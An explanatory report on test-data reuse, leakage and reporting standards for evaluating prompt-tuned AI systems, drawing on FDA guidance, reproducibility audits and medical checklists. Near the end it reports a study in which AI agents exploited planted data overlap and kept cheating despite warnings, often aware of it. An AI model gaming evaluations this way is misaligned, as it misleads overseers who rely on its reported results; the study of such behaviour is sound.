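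An earlier final text from the FDA separates training data, "tuning" data (which machine learning researchers usually call validation data) and test data, which should generally come from different sites. Developers should have no access to the test data while building the device. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and does not release a change that fails them. If an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself, the manufacturer may repeat the test.

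The same text recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original device, so that a series of small losses doesn't go unnoticed. If each version is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten updates could all pass while the device loses ten points. The help desk could do the same by including its first frozen prompt in every later comparison.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but describes them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what can change. It also asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data to explain how they will avoid learning too much about it.

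For years, FDA scientists have studied the problem of reusing test data. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, explain that each evaluation should ideally use new, independent data, and examine the reusable holdout as a way to manage with less. Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, extend the work to the AUC, a common measure of diagnostic accuracy. The AUC is the probability that an algorithm scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

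Protecting the test set too strictly can also block real improvements. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), a simulated developer kept retraining a model on new data and could test up to 15 updates on the same 800 cases. Updates were approved only if they showed a convincing gain in AUC. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate among all the tests, the last approved model had an average AUC of 0.75. Under a less conservative method, which also tested a series of updates planned in advance, the average was 0.80.

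The possible bias also depends on how much the developer learns from each test. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail", 15 tests have at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences of results. For a simple accuracy rate on 800 cases, Russo and Zou's bound then limits the average bias to about 8 percentage points. Seeing exact scores or individual errors would raise that limit. The consultancy Innolitics quotes FDA advice to restrict staff access to detailed results, with a "firewall" if necessary. It also warns that replacing a compromised test set could cost a company $100,000 to $500,000.

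The rules for generative AI are less settled. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026, sets no policy. The law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027 and to finalise wider guidance on managing AI devices, in draft since January 2025.

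Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them. But a change control plan depends on the manufacturer knowing when its device changes. A manufacturer that builds on a hosted model would need the provider to guarantee a fixed version and to announce its retirement early enough for the manufacturer to test a replacement.

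## What a report should disclose

Readers can't tell from a score of 78% whether the help desk team used its test set once or rewrote the prompt after every look at the results, so they depend on the team to tell them. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver presents some deliberately adjusted prompts, asks whether a reviewer could tell from one of them how much adjusting had gone on, and admits to being unable to.

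### How common the fault is

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers looked for errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. These papers covered 17 fields and found problems in 294 studies. All 22 reported data leakage, a false link between a model's inputs and the right answers created by how researchers collect, sample or prepare data. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

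These counts don't give a rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not draw a representative sample. They treat the total as a lower bound. Where the list gives the number of studies checked, the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

Leakage can overturn a conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars, four of which reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leaks, and the advantage disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

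Their classification of leaks covers data reuse thoroughly. It also covers testing on the same people when the claim is about new people. The help desk makes this mistake if its original raters mark the test answers and it then makes claims about raters in general. The classification doesn't cover weaknesses that old and new raters share, probably because most of the studies made predictions that researchers could check against recorded outcomes.

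Audits of language model studies have found large gaps in reporting. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 studies from leading medical journals. Seventy-four described how the researchers had created their prompts, but only 21 made clear whether any test data had been used to train the model or develop the prompt. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of 137 articles, only one article described any prompt testing. Some of these researchers may have written a single prompt and never changed it, so they couldn't have leaked test data by revising it, but readers can't distinguish them from researchers who tried many prompts.

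These audits don't show how often preference-learning papers have the same fault, but some of the datasets used in those papers have it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, overlaps with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

A team can also inherit a leak from the model it starts with. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained on feedback. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval, with reference solutions, without being shown them in its input. Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when every leaked example was counted as wrong. That adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

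### What existing standards ask

REFORMS is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. Nineteen researchers drew up its 32 recommended practices (Lyon, 2024, *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*). Authors must show that they used only training data to prepare the data and build the model, and explain how they handled duplicates and related samples and how they chose the model they report. Princeton University's template is labelled a beta version, and authors and referees decide which items apply.

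Medical researchers have gone further on prompts. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report what data they used to develop their prompts and how they designed and selected those prompts. They also ask for the qualifications of anyone who judged outputs, the instructions these judges received and how far they agreed. They present the guideline as a living document.

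MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy in healthcare. Its latest version, *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), asks authors to disclose any overlap between test data and the data used to adapt the model, and to summarise how many rounds of prompt revision they did. It encourages them to report failed prompts too. It also recommends stating whether the people who wrote the prompts had seen the test data, because someone who knows the test questions can write prompts that favour them without copying anything.

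*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bluethgen and colleagues, February 2026) has the strictest wording. This consensus checklist defines testing as a final evaluation on unseen data, "performed once, with no design choices informed by test feedback". It requires authors to confirm that they used no test data to optimise prompts, and to provide a version history of the prompts.

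CONSORT-AI serves a different purpose. It covers randomised trials of AI systems, such as the 41 trials in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, and focuses on which version of the system was used and how people worked with it. A trial with new patients can be sound regardless of how the developers tuned the system beforehand.

The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, covers whether a paper gives its data splits and explains how the authors chose their settings. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a voluntary guide published in 2023, recommends documenting test sets and involving assessors who did not help build the system.

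The EU's AI Act defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune the parts of it that are not learned. It defines testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. Feedback used to rewrite a prompt seems to count as validation data, though the definition doesn't mention prompts. The Act's detailed rules on these datasets apply to high-risk systems, which probably don't include an ordinary help desk.

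| Standard | Separation of tuning and testing | Feedback used to change prompts | Number of candidates tried | Whether test raters also supplied tuning feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Yes | Not specifically | Only how the model was chosen | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Each dataset described separately | Yes | Only how prompts were selected | No |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Yes, including any overlap | Yes | Rounds of revision | No |
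| REFINE | Yes, with a single final test | Yes | Version history of prompts | No |
| CONSORT-AI | No | No | No | No |
| NeurIPS checklist | Data splits | No | Only how settings were chosen | No |
| NIST framework | Documentation of test sets | No | No | No, but recommends independent assessors |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in its definitions | Not by name | No | No |

The last column shows the most serious gap for systems tuned on human feedback. A study could meet every item in REFINE even if the same ten people supplied the tuning feedback and scored the test.

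### A disclosure list

The following list combines the most useful requirements and fills that gap. A report on a system tuned with human feedback should give:

1. Where each batch of feedback went. The report should say which ratings the team used to make changes, which to choose between versions and which only to score the final choice. Ratings that a developer merely read belong with the tuning data, since they may have influenced later decisions. If the test questions were public, the report should also say whether the base model could have trained on them.
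2. The unit of separation, such as the question, conversation, customer or rater. "A random 20%" can leave related items on both sides. When Prasad and colleagues planted this kind of overlap, their automated judges found that AI agents had exploited it 82.5% of the time.
3. The number of candidates tried, including rejected ones. A reader needs this number to estimate how much of the winner's score is luck. If each version grew out of earlier scores, the report should say so, because a simple count then understates the problem.
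4. How many times anyone opened the test set, and who saw the results. One early look by the person writing the prompts can matter more than several by someone who changes nothing.
5. The frozen version and the date of freezing, with enough detail to identify the whole configuration and not just the model.
6. Validation and test results side by side. A large drop between them suggests overfitting or lucky selection. One of the gains that disappeared on the sealed test set in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had come from eight cases that improved and three that got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time.
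7. Intervals that allow for clustering by rater, because 400 marks from ten people can carry far less information than 400 independent marks. Fiedler recommends calculating intervals by repeatedly resampling the data in units that match the design. For the help desk, that means resampling whole raters instead of single marks.
8. Who the raters were, how the team recruited and instructed them, and how many of them had also supplied tuning or validation feedback. Without this, a reader can't distinguish an improvement in the answers from a better fit to those raters' tastes.

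Lumer and colleagues show that much of this disclosure is practical. For their research agent, they list every version of the prompt with its validation score, give the dated version of every model, report the topic overlap between datasets, and publish the candidate prompts. A reader can see that the winning version beat the runner-up by only 0.007 on validation, a difference too small to mean much on 24 tasks.

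### Two reports from the help desk

Suppose the help desk team follows its original plan, in which it tries 20 prompts on 100 questions and reports the best. It might write:

> We used 300 rated support answers to develop a new prompt for our assistant and held out 100 questions for evaluation. Approval on the held-out questions rose from 70% to 79%. The new assistant gives our customers better answers.

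Every number could be accurate, but the team used those 100 questions to pick the winning prompt, so the questions were not held out. Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts would produce most of the gain by luck. The report also omits that the same ten raters marked everything. No customer rated the new answers, so the report's last sentence is unsupported.

If the team instead follows the protocol with 200 training, 100 validation and 100 test questions, it could write:

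> We wrote five new prompts using ratings and comments on 200 questions. On 100 other questions, approval was 81% for the best of the five and 70% for the old prompt. The same ten raters marked both sets. On 3 March we froze the old prompt, the best new prompt and the model version, then tested them once on a further 100 questions. Before we began, we had put near-identical questions in the same set. Twenty new raters from the same agency each marked both prompts' answers to five test questions, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. Approval was 70% for the old prompt and 78% for the new one, a gain of 8 points (95% interval −4 to 20, calculated from the differences between raters). A product specialist who had taken no part in the tuning found a wrong price or deadline in six of the old prompt's answers and seven of the new one's. Raters like these probably prefer the new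 prompt on questions like these, but we have no evidence that it is more accurate, and we have not yet tested it with customers.

The interval comes from calculating the gain separately for each of the 20 raters. If those gains have a standard deviation of 25 points, their average has a standard error of 25/√20, or 5.6 points. With only 20 raters, the margin is 2.09 standard errors, or about 12 points. Treating the 100 questions as independent would give a slightly narrower interval, from −2 to 18.

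The second report is less impressive but more useful to a manager. The new prompt looks safe to try on some customers, and the specialist's count shows what to work on next.

### Matching the claim to the test

A team that can't afford a stronger test can still report its result honestly by making a narrower claim.

| Wording | What the team must have done |
|---|---|
| "Fits the ratings we collected" | Scored the system on feedback used to tune it |
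| "Scored highest of the 20 prompts we tried" | Compared all 20 on the same validation questions |
| "Our raters prefer its answers to new questions" | Frozen the system, then had the original raters mark answers to unseen questions |
| "Holds for new questions and new raters" | Done the same with enough raters who supplied no earlier feedback |
| "Gives correct answers more often" | Checked answers against facts or outcomes that played no part in tuning |
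| "Works better for later users" | Randomly assigned later customers to frozen old and new versions, and measured results for all of them |
| "Holds for new raters and later users" | Passed both the test with new raters and the test with later customers |

The report should also specify who and what each wording covers. New raters from the same agency don't represent every possible rater, and customers in March may differ from those in December. Similarly, Fiedler argues that a benchmark result applies beyond the questions tested only if they are representative of the wider set.

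Some common words hide the difference between these claims. Many readers take "validated" to mean final confirmation, even if the team used only a validation set. REFINE avoids the term "validation dataset" for this reason. A report can instead say "We used these questions to choose the prompt," which is longer but much harder to misread.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

A product team choosing a prompt for its own use may reasonably keep brief notes instead of writing a full report, and try the winning prompt on a few customers. Kapoor and Narayanan limit their proposals to scientific claims and observe that a rough idea of performance is often enough to decide whether to release a product. Once the team advertises an improvement, however, other people will rely on the reported figure and need to know where it came from.

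Most items on the list take little effort, because the team only has to report work it has already done. New raters and a sealed test set cost money, but a team without them can say so and make a narrower claim. Small projects can also plan to keep development and test data separate. The protocol in *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation* has only 50 medical charts, which the researchers will divide once between prompt development and final evaluation, before running any model. The final result will be imprecise, but the researchers won't have inflated it by tuning on the test charts.

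The list doesn't require companies to publish their prompts or customer feedback, which they may consider confidential. A company can simply report, for example, that it tried 20 prompts and that none of its test raters had supplied tuning feedback. Companies also have good reason to keep test questions private, because published questions can end up in a later model's training data. An outside auditor can compare the private records with the public report. If a company won't disclose even the counts, readers should treat its score as a validation score.

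A harder objection is that people will fill in the checklist without changing what they do. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared radiology studies published before and after TRIPOD-LLM appeared in July 2024. Reporting did not improve significantly on any item after correction for multiple comparisons, and the share of studies that gave their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. But the review ended in December 2024, so many of the later studies were probably finished before their authors could have read the checklist. The comparison therefore shows that reporting was poor, but it is little evidence of what checklists can achieve.

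In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but the improvement began before NeurIPS introduced the first of the conferences' checklists in 2019.

The evidence that checklists improve reporting of data splits is mixed. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing their splits grew by 0.3 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 2.1 points a year afterwards. At the other four conferences, the trend got worse after the organisers introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. The largest change at NeurIPS was in the share of papers describing their hardware, where growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Authors can describe their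 hardware in one line, so checklists may work best for facts that are easy to supply. However, some of the later trends cover only two or three years, and authors may choose conferences partly by their requirements. A paper can also accurately describe a split that leaks.

Prasad and colleagues tested something close to box-ticking, although with AI agents instead of people. Warning the agents against leakage and similar shortcuts reduced the cheating rate only from 60% to 54%. In a further test, the researchers asked agents to judge and justify the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and the cheating rate was 56% with or without this step. In most of the cheating runs, the agents showed some awareness of the problem.

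People may respond better than these agents did, but a signed statement that "test data were independent" is weak evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their own 21-question disclosure form can't prevent false claims, and that outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. Journals and customers should ask for things they can check, such as the log of test runs, the list of candidates with their scores, and anonymous codes showing which rater marked which set. For an important claim, they can also have someone outside the team run the frozen system on questions the team has never seen.
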